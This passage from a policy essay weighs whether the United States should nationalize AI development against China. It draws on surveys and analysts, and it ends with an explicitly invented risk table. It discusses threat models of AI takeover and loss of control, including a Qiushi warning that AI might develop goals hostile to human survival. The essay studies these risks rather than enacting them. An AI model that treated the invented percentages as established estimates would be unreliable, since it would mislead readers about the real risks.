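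Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, so a 2 percent cost from safety laws would use up three to six days of it. He cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold, which would be a loss of 8 to 17 months if the advantage started at tenfold. On these estimates, the chip sales would shrink the lead far more than the laws would, so it makes no sense to support the sales while opposing the laws because of China.

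Readers of Astral Codex Ten thought Alexander's estimate of 1 percent was far too low for some of the rules safety advocates want. One said that tracking chips would require companies to redesign how they sell them and build data centres. Another pointed out that advocates often ask for a cap on training at the level of the last frontier models, which would become a greater burden each year as companies bought more chips. A third distinguished light rules, which a country can sensibly adopt alone, from heavy ones that need an international agreement. Alexander's estimate is persuasive for the light rules. It doesn't cover the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new model in research, because companies would mainly lose time by waiting.

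This evidence supports the case for regulating private companies. If safety rules delay American companies by days, and even a large cut in computing power delays them by only a few months, the United States can be careful without first merging its companies, though it still needs a law that binds all of them.

### Whether Beijing is aiming for superintelligence

Many China specialists doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of such a race powerful but misleading. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, sees the same emphasis on using AI in the country's new Five-Year Plan. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers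 mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI.

Alexander argues that Chinese leaders wouldn't be so relaxed about having AI one or two years behind America's if they expected superintelligence. He thinks they plan to follow closely and win by using AI better in factories, drones and robots.

Others read the same policies differently. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Party is pursuing both AGI and wide adoption, and sees no need to choose between them. Hannas, Chang and Chou report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring another route to AGI, in which AI learns by acting in real environments. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which was a safe reading in 2017. But the new Five-Year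 Plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, so ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that reading increasingly hard to defend.

In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Yet Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A Chinese company could therefore start an intelligence explosion even if no Chinese official had asked for superintelligence.

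Some people in Beijing are aware of the danger. In mid-November, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that after an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

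On balance, this evidence suggests that China is not currently running a crash programme to build superintelligence, though published documents can't rule out a secret one. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that Beijing can redirect capital very quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity, so its disbelief in AGI is an "unstable parameter". This instability matters more for longer plans. A six-month American pause requires Beijing to stay uninterested only for that long, but a decade-long slowdown requires an agreement, because nobody can count on Beijing's disbelief lasting a decade while AI keeps improving.

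### Whether an American project would speed China up

No American project exists, so the closest evidence of how Beijing would respond to one is its response to American chip controls. The United States began to ban exports of Nvidia's advanced chips in late 2022. The following year, Xi Jinping set up a secretive Party commission, which now coordinates the effort to overcome such restrictions. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, Buckley and Barnes also describe a special team at the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. Foreign officials told them that the team helps companies acquire and smuggle chips and reports directly to the minister. In January 2026, Xi called for "extraordinary measures" to develop core technologies.

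American pressure therefore seems to have made Beijing try harder, although it might have wanted its own chips anyway. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that this effort hasn't yet made up for the lost chips. Beijing could also respond to an American merger by trying harder and still lack the chips to speed up. If each country pooled all its computing power, the American project would have about 16 times as much. Beijing might then rely more on theft or sabotage, so its inability to speed up wouldn't make the project safe.

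Beijing steers its AI companies but has not taken them over. According to the Cairo Review, perhaps the most important trigger for a takeover would be evidence that the United States had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with different incentives. Beijing could easily mistake an American national project for such evidence. Chinese analysts already cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington puts security claims above the limits a private company sets.

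Even then, Beijing would probably start by tightening licences, placing more Party officials inside companies and deciding who gets computing power. A formal takeover could drive away the young researchers and entrepreneurs on whom Chinese AI depends. A Chinese project might therefore be larger and better protected than today's companies but less inventive, as Davidson and Hadshar feared an American one would be.

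Open-source AI complicates the US–China race. In July, Xi presented China as the champion of open-source AI and challenged American influence over the rules, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). A country that publishes its best models can't easily hold a secret lead. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. ChinaTalk's interview *Kimi and Xi* covers whether Beijing has any way to catch such a model before release, and includes full nationalization as one of three scenarios for Chinese AI.

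American restraint might instead slow China down. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismisses as "complete BS" the idea that China would carry on and win if America slowed. ChinaTalk gives a better-supported version of the claim, arguing that Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, whatever their government wanted. Neither source gives direct evidence that Beijing would choose to hold back.

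American companies also have an interest in how Washington answers these questions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Lawfare describes how lobbyists later used the race to argue against state regulation. This interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false.

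### Trust in officials and in company heads

Safety researchers who want the United States ahead of China sometimes have different reasons. In an online discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant valued a larger American lead mainly because the country could use more of it for safety work without needing anyone else's cooperation. Another had heard the same people cite the risk of AI takeover in one setting and the values of China's rulers in another, apparently depending on which seemed more likely to convince the listener.

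The first reason requires trust in the people who would decide how to use the lead. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he also said that people had to watch it. He promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it. A project under his command might build a long lead and use none of it. The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model in June show that officials can act against a model when they are worried. But the Cairo Review describes several agencies improvising the decision with a cloud provider, and says that the government gave no evidence or details of the weakness it feared.

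Distrust of company heads is a reason to nationalize only for people who trust officials more, as Aschenbrenner does. Davidson and Hadshar would trust neither company heads nor officials with sole control, and Barnett and Scher think it would be dangerous for anyone to hold a superintelligence, even with good intentions.

In the February survey of AI safety leaders, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into addressing the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the mean was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Because the question was about extra effort, respondents may still have considered misaligned AI the larger danger but thought it already received enough attention. They also weren't asked whether they feared presidents more than chief executives, though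 one wrote that the risk of an authoritarian state was likely to come from the national security establishment.

Selection bias affects this result more than most. A critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, and had promoted memos that called for more work on human takeover. One of the organizers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning and Anthropic as groups that think differently from the main cluster. The survey is good evidence that fear of human takeover has spread among people who work on existential risk, but not of how common that fear is in the whole field.

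In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, few of whom would have called themselves safety researchers, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents rated how much they trusted various institutions to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military only 0.73. Members of the American public, asked similar questions in 2018, gave the military 1.56 and the United Nations 1.06.

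Researchers also trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other technology companies. These results predate ChatGPT, the commercial race and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now. They do suggest that a military project could have trouble keeping researchers, since 31 percent of the 2019 respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

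Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report the most relevant survey of the public in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The six choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public–private partnership, a multinational partnership, and no oversight. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose one of the six picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

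Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Respondents who were more worried about China were more likely to favor their own country's institutions. With their other answers held constant, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership on a ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14 percent. Each extra point of support for monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent. A politician who presents AI as a contest with China may therefore win support for a national project at the expense of a joint one.

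### A comparison with invented numbers

These beliefs can be combined in a simple calculation. All its inputs are invented, and the three risks are simply added, which overstates the total a little because more than one disaster could happen. Let *m* be the months of slack, meaning the time that a developer can spend on safety without being overtaken. The chance of losing control of AI is

40% × 2<sup>−*m*/6</sup>,

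so it starts at 40 percent and halves with every six months of slack. A private race has 1 month of slack, a 3 percent risk of war and a 5 percent risk that people use AI to take over. A national project has 9 months of slack, but raises the risk of war to 10 percent and of takeover by people to 8 percent.

| Assumptions | Private race | National project |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43.6% | 32.1% |
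| The project carries a 25% risk of takeover by people | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| The project has only 3 months of slack | 43.6% | 46.3% |
| Loss-of-control risk starts at 10%, not 40% | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The project does better in the first row because its extra slack cuts the risk of losing control from 35.6 to 14.1 percent. It no longer does better if its takeover risk is above about 19 percent, if it has less than about four months of slack, or if the starting risk of losing control is below about 19 percent.

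People in this debate disagree about these inputs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a low enough risk from misalignment that something like the last row applies to them. Kokotajlo doubts that a country still racing China could slow down by more than a few months, which is the situation in the third row. Even the 9 months in the first row would use up the whole American lead, including the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models. With 7 months instead of 9, the project's total rises to 35.8 percent.

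The table also leaves out regulation. If a law gave private companies 6 months of slack without changing the other two risks, the companies' total risk would be 28 percent, lower than the project's in the first row. A supporter of nationalization would have to argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that no such law could work.

To include a halt in the same comparison, suppose it carries a 5 percent total risk if it holds, and that the private race resumes if it fails. Attempting a halt is then less risky than the project, at 32.1 percent, only if the halt has more than about a 30 percent chance of holding. That required chance is low given how much safer a successful halt would be, but a failed halt might leave a more dangerous race than before, with hidden projects and less trust between governments. If the resumed race carried a 55 percent risk, the halt would need about a 46 percent chance of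 holding.
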